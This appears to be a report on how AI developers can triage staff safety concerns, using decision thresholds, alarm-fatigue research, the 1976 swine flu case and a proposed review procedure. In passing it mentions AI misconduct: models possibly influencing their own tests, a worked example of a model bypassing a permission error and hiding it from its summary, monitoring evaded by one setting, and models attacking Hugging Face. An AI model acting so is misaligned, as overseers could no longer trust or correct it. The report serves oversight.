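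None of these studies tested concerns about AI models, and disagreeing with experts doesn't show that a model is wrong, since a model with better judgement than the ten researchers would also have disagreed with them. But suppose the accuracy rates in *TASTE* applied to safety concerns, so that a model shown one correct and one incorrect concern would prefer the correct one 60% of the time. If a company received 100 concerns, of which 10 were correct, and halved its reviewing time by reading only the 50 that the model ranked highest, it would find about 6 of the correct concerns and miss the other 4. It would find about 8 if experts with 77% accuracy did the ranking, and about 5 if it chose the 50 at random. These estimates assume that the scores for correct and incorrect concerns follow bell curves of the same width.

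The problem may be worse for unusual concerns. A model trained to agree with experts more often will probably learn what most experts think, and could then reject the same strange but correct claims that human reviewers tend to reject. The model may also have to judge concerns about itself or a closely related model. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for evaluating Opus 4.6. It saw no sign of interference by the model, but acknowledged that a misaligned model could have influenced its own tests.

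Models are much better at research when they can measure the results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems while a separate agent wrote the code. Over the eight problems combined, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better than the combined results of the best human expert on each one, and it needed less than half as much computing power to reach the same score. This suggests that a company would do better to ask a model how to test the engineer's claim about four suspicious logs than to ask whether the claim is worth investigating.

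An AI developer that relies on staff opinions should collect each person's opinion separately, as a percentage, before any discussion. It should follow up on reassuring answers as carefully as on worrying ones, report missing answers as missing, and include the minority's reasons with the result. It can let a model raise the priority of a concern, but shouldn't let a model close one.

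## How much evidence should trigger which action

Once a company has its reviewers' estimates as percentages, it must decide what percentage is high enough to act on. That depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that a concern is correct. Let $C$ be the total loss to the company and its users if the company acts on an incorrect concern (a false alarm). Let $M$ be the extra harm if the company sets aside a correct concern instead of acting on it (a false dismissal).

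Acting is a mistake only if the concern is incorrect, so its expected cost is $(1-p)C$. Setting the concern aside is a mistake only if it is correct, so the expected cost of that is $pM$. Acting is the better choice when $(1-p)C < pM$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C}{C+M}$$

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this rule into medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*. Doctors often follow something like it without calculating it. As *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out, they may treat a patient for malaria even when it isn't very likely, because the disease can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

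### A worked example

Take the security specialist's suspicion about hacking. Say that 5% of suspicions like this one are correct, that a short hold costs 1, and that launching a harmful model costs 50. (The units don't matter, only the ratio.) The threshold is

$$\frac{1}{1+50} \approx 2\%$$

The specialist's 5% estimate is above the threshold, so the company should hold the launch while someone tests the model. Given these costs, anyone who wants to launch needs strong evidence that it is safe to do so.

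The test detects 80% of real problems and wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases. If the company ran it on 1,000 such suspicions, it would get these results:

| | Test finds a problem | Test finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion correct | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Suspicion incorrect | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Share correct | 30% | 1.2% | 5% |

If the test finds a problem, $p$ rises to about 30% and the hold continues. If it finds nothing, $p$ falls to about 1.2%, below the threshold, and the hold ends.

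The calculation slightly overstates the benefit of the hold because it assumes that holding the launch removes the danger. A hold helps only if somebody uses it to find the problem, and this test misses one problem in five. Allowing for that, the hold is worthwhile when $0.8 \times 50 \times p > 1$, or when $p$ is above 2.5%.

### Other base rates and other costs

The same test can lead to very different decisions, depending on how often concerns of that kind are correct. With the threshold still at 2%:

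| Base rate | After a positive result | After a negative result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.02% | Never hold |
| 1% | 7.5% | 0.2% | Test without a hold, and hold if the result is positive |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% | Hold, and end the hold if the result is negative |
| 20% | 67% | 5.3% | Hold, and keep holding even if the result is negative |

The test isn't worth running in the top row, since neither result would change what the company does. In the bottom row, one negative result isn't enough, but a second would bring $p$ down to about 1.2%, provided the second test doesn't tend to miss the same problems as the first.

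The harm from a wrong decision matters just as much. If a harmful launch is 10 times as bad as an unnecessary hold, the threshold is 9%, and the company should test the specialist's suspicion without holding the launch. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%, and ending the hold would take three independent negative results.

$M$ depends partly on whether the company can undo a launch. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, which limited the damage. A company that publishes a model's weights can't get them back, so it should delay the release on weaker evidence.

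### Graded holds

A company has more options than launching and not launching. These invented costs give each action its own threshold, with $M$ still at 50:

| Action | Cost if the concern is incorrect | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the model's real work for the problem | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| Hold the launch for a few days | 1 | 2% |
| Launch only to a small group of vetted users | 5 | 9% |
| Delay for months and retrain the model | 25 | 33% |
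| Abandon the model | 100 | 67% |

After a positive test, the specialist's 30% justifies a restricted launch but not retraining. After a negative one, 1.2% is too little for a hold but enough for continued monitoring. (The thresholds assume that each action prevents all the harm. If monitoring prevented only half of it, its threshold would be 0.4%, which is still below 1.2%.)

Evidence that passes the threshold for an action shows only that the action is better than doing nothing. If a restricted launch and a long delay would both remove the danger, the company should choose the less disruptive one. It should also prefer actions it can reverse, because it will usually know more in a week.

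### Four objections

**The inputs are guesses.** Nobody knows that a harmful launch would be exactly 50 times as bad as a short hold. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, think this is the main reason why few doctors use Pauker and Kassirer's rule, and suggest turning it round. Instead of estimating both costs, ask whether a false dismissal would be at least

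$$\frac{1-p}{p}$$

times as bad as a false alarm. For the specialist's suspicion, that is 19 times before the test, about 2.4 times after a positive result and about 86 times after a negative one. People who could never agree on a value for $M$ may easily agree that it is more than 2.4 times $C$. Where the answer isn't obvious, the decision is close, and the company should probably put its effort into a better estimate of $p$.

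**Extreme stakes can justify any hold.** If a catastrophe would be ten million times as bad as a short hold, a one-in-ten-million chance of it is enough to justify the hold, so anyone who can imagine a bad enough catastrophe could stop every launch. Part of the answer is that $p$ must be the probability of the harm in question. If there is a 5% chance that a model has some flaw and a far smaller chance that the flaw would kill millions of people, the harm of those deaths shouldn't be multiplied by 5%. Holds can also do extreme harm, for example if the delayed model would have found security flaws before attackers did. Once nobody can name a feasible test that would change the estimate, the company is abandoning the launch rather than holding it, and should weigh the much greater harm of that. These points don't fully answer the objection, because the rule still supports a very long delay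 if there is a credible one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe, but that seems right.

A company with forty concerns and three reviewers doesn't have time to test every concern with more than a 2% chance of being correct, so it should consider how much each hour of testing is likely to find. For example, it should test a concern with a 2% chance of being correct that takes one hour before an equally serious one with a 5% chance that takes 20 hours, because the one-hour test has eight times the chance per hour of finding a real problem.

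**Repeated false alarms may lead people to stop taking holds seriously.** A 2% threshold allows holds when as few as one warning in 50 is correct. Even in the worked example, 19 out of 20 initial holds would be false alarms.

### Evidence on alarm fatigue

About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter noted that researchers had found little evidence that false alarms made people ignore warnings. They compared places with different false alarm rates and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where the recent local rate was higher, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported. The places may have differed in ways the comparison didn't capture,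 so the finding is suggestive but not conclusive.

Hospitals provide more direct evidence, because researchers there can ask staff how they respond to alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts from monitoring systems. Some staff ignored alarms, including ones that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and some switched them off. Another review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported a bigger drop in vigilance, than nurses who received fewer than 10. But busy wards may produce both more alerts and more tired nurses, so the number of alerts may not explain the difference.

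In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue, having too much to process and getting used to seeing the same alert. If the cause is overload, a company needs fewer or better-sorted concerns. If it is repetition, the company should reopen a concern only when somebody has new evidence.

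A reviewer at an AI developer might see a few concerns a week, each written by a colleague, whereas a nurse may hear dozens of automatic alarms in a day. Fatigue is therefore probably weaker among reviewers, though nobody seems to have measured it. The company can allow for it by adding it to $C$, the cost of a false alarm. If fatigue doubled $C$, the threshold in the worked example would rise from 2% to about 4%, and the first hold would still be worthwhile.

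Some of this harm is avoidable. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that being open can reduce scepticism about their warnings. If a company explains why it held a launch at 5% and what the test then found, its staff have less reason to think somebody panicked.

### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976, flu broke out among Army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one died after going on an overnight hike while ill. On 12 February, the Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four patients, including the recruit who died. Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. By March, investigators had found 13 sick soldiers and signs that several hundred more had caught the virus, but no spread between people outside the camp.

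Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstructed what happened next from files and interviews. When the CDC's expert advisers met on 10 March, most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but none of them said a number aloud. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked at what point they would stop preparing to immunise everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead. The group never answered his question.

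David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memo describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and calling for a decision within two weeks. When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked about the probability, an official told him it was unknown. This refusal to guess didn't prevent a bad estimate. That same day, five days after the advisers had met, Mathews wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

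Injections began on 1 October, after a long dispute over who would pay if the vaccine hurt people. In November doctors began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal paralysis, in recently vaccinated people. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, after vaccinating more than 40 million people. The risk of the syndrome seemed to be about 11 times higher with the vaccine than without it, but was still only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of dying from it was about 1 in 2 million. The epidemic never came, and only one case that autumn, in Missouri, had no direct link to pigs.

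It would be easy to conclude that the government should have ignored such a small chance, but the threshold rule doesn't clearly support that. Take a very low estimate, with a 2% chance that the virus would spread and a 2% chance that it would then be as deadly as in 1918. The chance of both is 1 in 2,500. If a million people would have died, that is an expected loss of 400 lives. Vaccinating all 213 million Americans at the death rate seen later would have cost about 100. On lives alone, then, vaccination could have been better than doing nothing, provided the vaccine worked and arrived in time. (Nobody knew the risk of the vaccine in March, and the sum leaves out money, milder pandemics and damage to the CDC's reputation.)

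But Neustadt and Fineberg argue that officials should have taken a third option, ordering the vaccine at once and starting mass injections only if a trigger that everyone could understand was met, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Only the manufacturing decision was urgent, because producers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters. Sencer had tied the two decisions together, so the deadline for buying eggs became the deadline for deciding whether to inject the entire population.

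Waiting was risky because the vaccine took two weeks to work, and officials feared that air travel would spread the virus faster than clinics could respond. Some sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and finished vaccinating within two months of a new outbreak. That may have been optimistic. The actual programme reached under a fifth of the population in about eleven weeks, although a visible epidemic would have made people hurry. Edwin Kilbourne, one of the advisers, still defended immediate vaccination thirty years later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, but accept that the decision to start injections on the evidence from Fort Dix can be seriously questioned.

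By December, months of searching had found almost no swine flu, so $p$ had fallen, and the paralysis cases had raised $C$. Stopping was sensible, but officials had to improvise because nobody had decided in March how many months without cases, or how many side effects, would justify it. Sencer and Millar add that making the programme a presidential initiative made it harder to change. Congress's auditors later recommended setting fixed points for re-evaluating such programmes. Neustadt and Fineberg also wanted officials to write down their assumptions so that a later review could check them.

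An AI developer can separate preparing from acting in much the same way. While the specialist's suspicion is at 5%, the company can book evaluators, keep the previous model running and draft the rules for a restricted launch. These steps waste little if the suspicion is wrong and save time if it's right. Before the hold begins, the company should also write down the review date and which results would end the hold or lead to stronger action.

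### Keeping a minority view alive

A negative test ends the specialist's hold, but 10 of the 865 suspicions that the test clears are correct. If everyone then stops looking, nobody will find them. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this problem with a mathematical model, in papers published in 2007 and 2010. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, describe how it works:

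1. A group of doctors has an old drug that works half the time and a new one that is slightly better or slightly worse. They don't know which, though it is in fact better.
2. Each doctor starts with a random opinion and prescribes whichever drug seems better to a batch of patients.
3. Each doctor sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with, and updates their opinion by Bayes' theorem.
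4. They repeat this until they agree. If they all give up on the new drug, they get no more data about it, so they can never discover their mistake.

When every doctor sees every result, one unlucky batch of results can make them all stop prescribing the new drug at once. When the doctors form a ring and each sees only two neighbours' results, some usually keep prescribing it long enough to show that it works. Doctors in the ring take longer to agree but are right more often.

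In the 2010 version, Zollman found that stubborn doctors could have the same effect. But if the doctors were both stubborn and poorly connected, they disagreed for too long and the group did worse than with either trait alone, according to quotations collected in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*. Zollman's main historical example was the bacterial theory of ulcers. He thought researchers had dropped it too soon after a negative study in 1954, but they had largely abandoned it before then.

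Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with a wider range of numbers and found that limiting communication helped noticeably only when the group was small, the batches of data were small and the two options were nearly equal. Zollman had assumed that the old drug worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten doctors each treating 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. Bigger groups also gained little from the ring. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group was right 99.1% of the time and the ring 100%, but the ring took 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

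A handful of reviewers looking for a rare behaviour in a few hundred runs may well be in that narrow range. Even so, it would be odd for a company that is short of data to hide some of it from its reviewers. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies, such as having some people keep testing the less popular option or requiring a minimum amount of data before anyone drops it. Either would let the specialist keep investigating for a while after the launch and share every result. That extra time should be limited, since Wu and O'Connor (2023) warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that maintaining rival views can also do harm by delaying agreement on the right one.

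For each concern, an AI developer should write down its estimates of $p$, $C$ and $M$ and choose the least disruptive action that would deal with the danger. It should prepare stronger measures early but take them only when the evidence passes their higher thresholds. Every hold should start with a review date and a stated result that would end it.

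## A triage procedure built from these findings

An AI developer can combine these practices into one eight-step procedure. The time limits below are in working days and suit a concern about a launch that is a week or two away.

| Step | Owner | Time limit | Record | Failure it answers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Take down the concern in the reporter's own words | Intake officer | 1 day | Original text and evidence | Swine flu memo | Proposal |
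| 2. Sort it by severity and testability | Intake officer and a second reader | 1 day | Estimates of $p$, $C$ and $M$, and reasons for any rejection | Semmelweis, Lykoudis | Some evidence |
| 3. Name a reviewer with no stake in the launch | Safety officer | 1 day | The reviewer's interests | Challenger | Some evidence |
| 4. Agree on a test and run it | Reviewer | 1 day to agree, 5 to run | Prediction, number of runs, meaning of each result | N-rays, cold fusion | Good evidence |
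| 5. Hold the launch if necessary | Safety officer | Ends on day 10 | End date, and results that would end it sooner | Swine flu vaccinations | Threshold follows from arithmetic, the rest is a proposal |
| 6. Decide in writing | Named executive | 1 day | Separate findings on the claim and on the process | The closed O-ring file | Proposal |
| 7. Hear any appeal | Board committee | 5 days | Both sides' arguments and the outcome | Columbia | Proposal |
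| 8. Re-examine closed files | Outside assessor | Every quarter | Reversals and their causes | The NRC's incomplete DPO records | Proposal |

Without an appeal, a concern takes at most ten days from intake to decision. The time limits are proposals too, and a company should adjust them once it has handled a few cases.

Only the agreed test has good evidence. The evidence for a second reader and an independent reviewer is weaker, since it comes mostly from journal editors, drug research and a few NRC employees. The steps marked as proposals address real failures but might not have prevented them.

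### How the steps work

The intake officer copies the report word for word, because a summary can make the reporter sound more or less certain than they were. The officer also asks for the transcripts, the model version and the number of logs the reporter searched.

Anonymous reporters can't easily answer questions or negotiate a test. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a government-led project, recommends offering dissenters a surrogate to represent them. It also recommends that a dissent channel resolve concerns instead of just receiving them.

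The two readers then sort the concern:

| | A test could settle it within a week | No test could settle it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Severe if correct | Test it now, and hold the launch if $p$ is above the threshold | Test any part that can be tested, collect staff opinions separately, and tell the board committee |
| Minor if correct | Test it when a reviewer is free | Record it and watch for more cases |

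Severity is how bad the outcome would be if the concern were correct. A reader who doubts the concern should lower $p$ but not the severity, because lowering both would count the same doubt twice.

It's hard to find a reviewer with no stake. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), outside evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, and many employees of AI companies would fail that test. A more realistic standard for employees is that the reviewer didn't work on the model, doesn't report to anyone who did, and won't receive a bonus for its launch.

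A hold can begin as soon as the readers have sorted the concern. If the responsible team takes two days to hand over its logs, the hold lasts two days longer. If the reporter delays, the reviewer designs the test without them.

In the decision, the executive should record the concern as correct, partly correct, not supported or untested. "Untested" is included so that nobody later counts an unexamined concern as incorrect. In its framework, OpenAI already promises a record of its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

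Either side can appeal within two days by pointing to an error or to new evidence. The hold still ends on schedule unless the board committee extends it.

### A vague concern that proves correct

A tester writes to the intake officer that a new chatbot's advice "gets worse after a few hours", but can't say how. The launch is six days away.

The intake officer asks for the conversations that gave this impression. The tester finds three, each 120 to 200 messages long, out of about 30 long conversations. The readers consider the concern easy to test, and also severe because people in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours. They put $p$ at 15%, well above a 2% threshold for a short hold, so the safety officer moves the launch from day six to day ten.

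The reviewer and the tester turn the impression into a prediction that the model gives poor advice more often after 150 messages. They choose 200 questions about health, money and law, and ask each one twice, once in a new conversation and once after 150 messages of ordinary chat. Two judges grade the answers without knowing which conversation each came from. The tester and the responsible team agree beforehand that 15 or more extra poor answers in the long conversations would confirm the concern, 5 or fewer would count against it, and anything in between would require more questions.

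| | Poor after 150 messages | Good after 150 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Poor in a new conversation | 4 | 4 |
| Good in a new conversation | 26 | 166 |

The model gives 30 poor answers in long conversations and 8 in new ones, so the concern holds up. Of the 30 questions on which the grade changed, 26 got worse. If length made no difference, the chance of at least 26 getting worse would be

$$\frac{1}{2^{30}}\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{30}{k} \approx 0.00003$$

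The executive records the concern as correct and notes in the file that every earlier evaluation used conversations of fewer than ten messages, and that nobody had broken a rule. The company launches on day ten with a limit on conversation length while the team looks for the cause. The tester suspects that the model picks up the user's mood, but the test didn't examine this, so the executive lists the cause as unknown.

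### A confident concern that proves wrong

An infrastructure engineer reports that a model is hiding its intentions and that the company must cancel the launch. The engineer attaches three transcripts. In each, the model got around a permission error and left the workaround out of its summary for the user, after writing in its reasoning that the user didn't need to know.

The intake officer learns that the engineer found these transcripts by searching 40,000 of them for that phrase. The readers put $p$ at only 1%. But a model that deceives its overseers could do perhaps 1,000 times as much harm as a short hold, which lowers the threshold to 0.1%. The safety officer therefore holds the launch, regardless of how confident the engineer is.

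The reviewer separates what the engineer saw from what the engineer concluded. The model did leave the permission errors out of its summary. The engineer thinks it hides whatever would worry its overseers, while the responsible team blames an instruction that limits summaries to 100 words. If the engineer is right, the model should omit worrying details more often than harmless ones of the same length. If the team is right, it should omit both about equally often, and rarely omit either when allowed to write longer summaries.

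They build 600 tasks from real work, each with one worrying detail and one harmless detail, and lift the word limit for half the tasks. Both sides agree that a gap of ten percentage points in either half would support the engineer.

| Summaries | Worrying detail missing | Harmless detail missing |
|---|---|---|
| 300 with the word limit | 72 | 75 |
| 300 without it | 5 | 6 |

The results fit the team's explanation. With the limit, the model omitted worrying details one percentage point less often than harmless ones, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 points less often to 6 points more often. The executive records the claim of concealment as not supported. The test looked for only one kind of concealment, so it doesn't show that the model has no hidden intentions.

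The reviewer shows the engineer the results before anyone else sees them and invites the engineer to look for mistakes. The written answer starts with what the engineer got right. About a quarter of the short summaries didn't mention a permission error, so the company will give errors their own section. The answer then explains why the results are evidence against concealment and what would reopen the case, such as a model leaving out worrying details when it has plenty of space. Colleagues who had heard the claim get the same explanation, with no remarks about the engineer's judgement.

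The engineer keeps their project and their access. If their next performance rating falls, someone outside their chain of command compares it with earlier ratings and asks the manager to justify the change. The engineer can go on disagreeing, but the company doesn't have to run another test without new evidence. If they had also sent the transcripts to a journalist, the company would deal with that separately.

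### Measuring the procedure

There seems to be little published evidence on how well AI developers handle internal reports. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a lab whose staff report worrying model behaviour on an internal chat platform and decide how intensively to investigate each incident. The lab acknowledges that nobody has evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models or lead to effective fixes.

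Re-examining a random sample of dismissed concerns is probably the most useful measurement. A small audit can reveal a badly broken process, but it can't show that a process works well. For example, if a company dismissed 120 concerns in a year, and an assessor investigated 30 of them and found that 3 were correct, the best estimate would be that 12 of the 120 were correct, but the true number could be anywhere from about 4 to 30. Even if the assessor found none, up to nine correct concerns could easily remain among the other 90.

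The assessor should also investigate every dismissed concern that would be severe if correct, and report those results separately so that they don't distort the estimate. The company can test whether the assessor recognises correct concerns by including a few that it already knows to be correct, with the original decisions removed. For each dismissal, the assessor should say whether the concern was correct and whether dismissing it was reasonable at the time.

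Reversals are also worth tracking. If appeals and audits never change a decision over several years, either the original decisions are excellent or nobody is seriously reconsidering them. The planted concerns can help labs tell which.

The company should publish how many concerns it received, tested, upheld, dismissed and left untested, along with its holds, appeals, reversals and typical response times. A company with only a few cases can publish yearly totals so that readers can't identify the reporters.

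The share of concerns upheld belongs in those figures but makes a bad target. Imagine two similar companies:

| | Concerns received | Upheld | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Company B | 200 | 40 | 20% |

Company A looks better by this measure, but Company B found 25 more problems. A manager with a target of 75% could reach it by discouraging reports from anyone who isn't sure, and the tester with the vague impression would be among the first to keep quiet. A low target would be just as bad, since reviewers could meet it by dismissing correct concerns. The share is useful for estimating base rates, as long as the company calculates it separately for each kind of concern and leaves out untested ones.

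### Escalation beyond management

An appeal to the board won't help much if the board gets all its information from the managers who made the decision. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose giving outside evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its own offices. Their findings would go up through three tiers:

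1. A senior employee responsible for safety receives the findings and is formally accountable for the response.
2. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.
3. If those fail, particularly serious concerns go to a government body.

Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with the company's own tiers. They would add the government later, because developers who take part voluntarily may refuse if evaluators can report them to the authorities.

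These findings don't establish what should trigger escalation. One option is to use events that require no interpretation. A concern could go to the board automatically if a hold reaches its end date without a decision, if an executive overrules the reviewer, or if an audit reverses the dismissal of a severe concern.

There is some evidence that embedded evaluators find real problems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could route an agent's activity around the monitoring. Anthropic fixed another bug within 24 hours of hearing about it. But METR's public report described no formal procedure for handling a refusal by Anthropic to fix a problem, so the pilot did not test escalation.

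The proposal covers evaluators' own findings, not employees' concerns, although the two can overlap. Employees may tell evaluators about worries they haven't raised with management. Charnock and colleagues count such disclosures as a risk to a company's confidential information, but they also value staff interviews for revealing what documents leave out. An evaluator who hears of a concern this way could test it without naming the source.

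The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, asks for prompt, unfiltered communication with boards, candid one-on-one conversations with staff, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues when the findings are unflattering. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. It warns that the work may not achieve much if the findings have little influence on decisions.

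The arrangements companies have announced are narrower than these proposals. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, and one of them, Apollo Research, is placing six people inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman promised.

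Under the pilot's terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An employee can therefore give Apollo a lead but can't count on Apollo to make the concern public. The pilot focuses on alignment and safeguards, so hearing employees' appeals or auditing dismissed concerns would probably need a separate agreement.

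### Objections

The procedure slows some launches. The tester's concern held up a launch for four days, and ten such holds a year would add up to forty. Incidents cause delays too. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", as Charnock and colleagues note. It's unclear whether a procedure like this would have prevented the attack, so this example shows only that skipping the checks can also lead to delays.

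A harder problem is that someone who opposes every launch could file one concern after another. A concern doesn't start a hold until the readers judge that $p$ is above the threshold, and they can merge concerns that the same test would settle. A reporter can still gain leverage by describing a catastrophe, so the readers should estimate how likely it is and begin with the quickest test that could rule it out. A company can discipline someone who knowingly files a false report, but not someone who is merely wrong.

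More people will see confidential information, especially if some of them work for other organisations. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed laptops, access logs, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a waiting period before they can join a competitor. They argue that, with strict enough rules, an evaluator might pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to join a rival straight away.

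Clear rules would also protect employees. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed this autumn had worked closely with outside organisations, and one was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they acted within their jobs and that colleagues are now afraid to speak. They ask OpenAI to state how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI has defended the dismissals, alleging a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but a written list of what staff may share, and with whom, would have made the dispute easier to settle.

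Management could also bias the procedure by choosing friendly reviewers or outside assessors who hope to be hired again. The board committee should appoint both, and executives shouldn't be able to remove them mid-case. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators or having colleagues from outside the company review their findings. None of this will stop a board and a chief executive who both decide to ignore a warning. But the procedure would leave a signed record of what they knew, which might make them more careful and would help a regulator or a court afterwards.

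### What a small developer could drop

At a company of thirty people that adapts other developers' models, one person can record and sort concerns, and an outside adviser can hear appeals. The company doesn't need an intake officer, a board committee for appeals or embedded assessors. If it receives eight concerns a year, it can reread every dismissed one in an afternoon instead of sampling them.

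A small developer should still keep the reporter's own words, a reviewer from outside the launch team, a written test, an end date for any hold, and a decision with reasons. These take a few pages of writing and perhaps some help from another company. How much a developer can drop also depends on what its models can do, so a company of thirty people with a model that could break into well-defended networks should keep the outside review.
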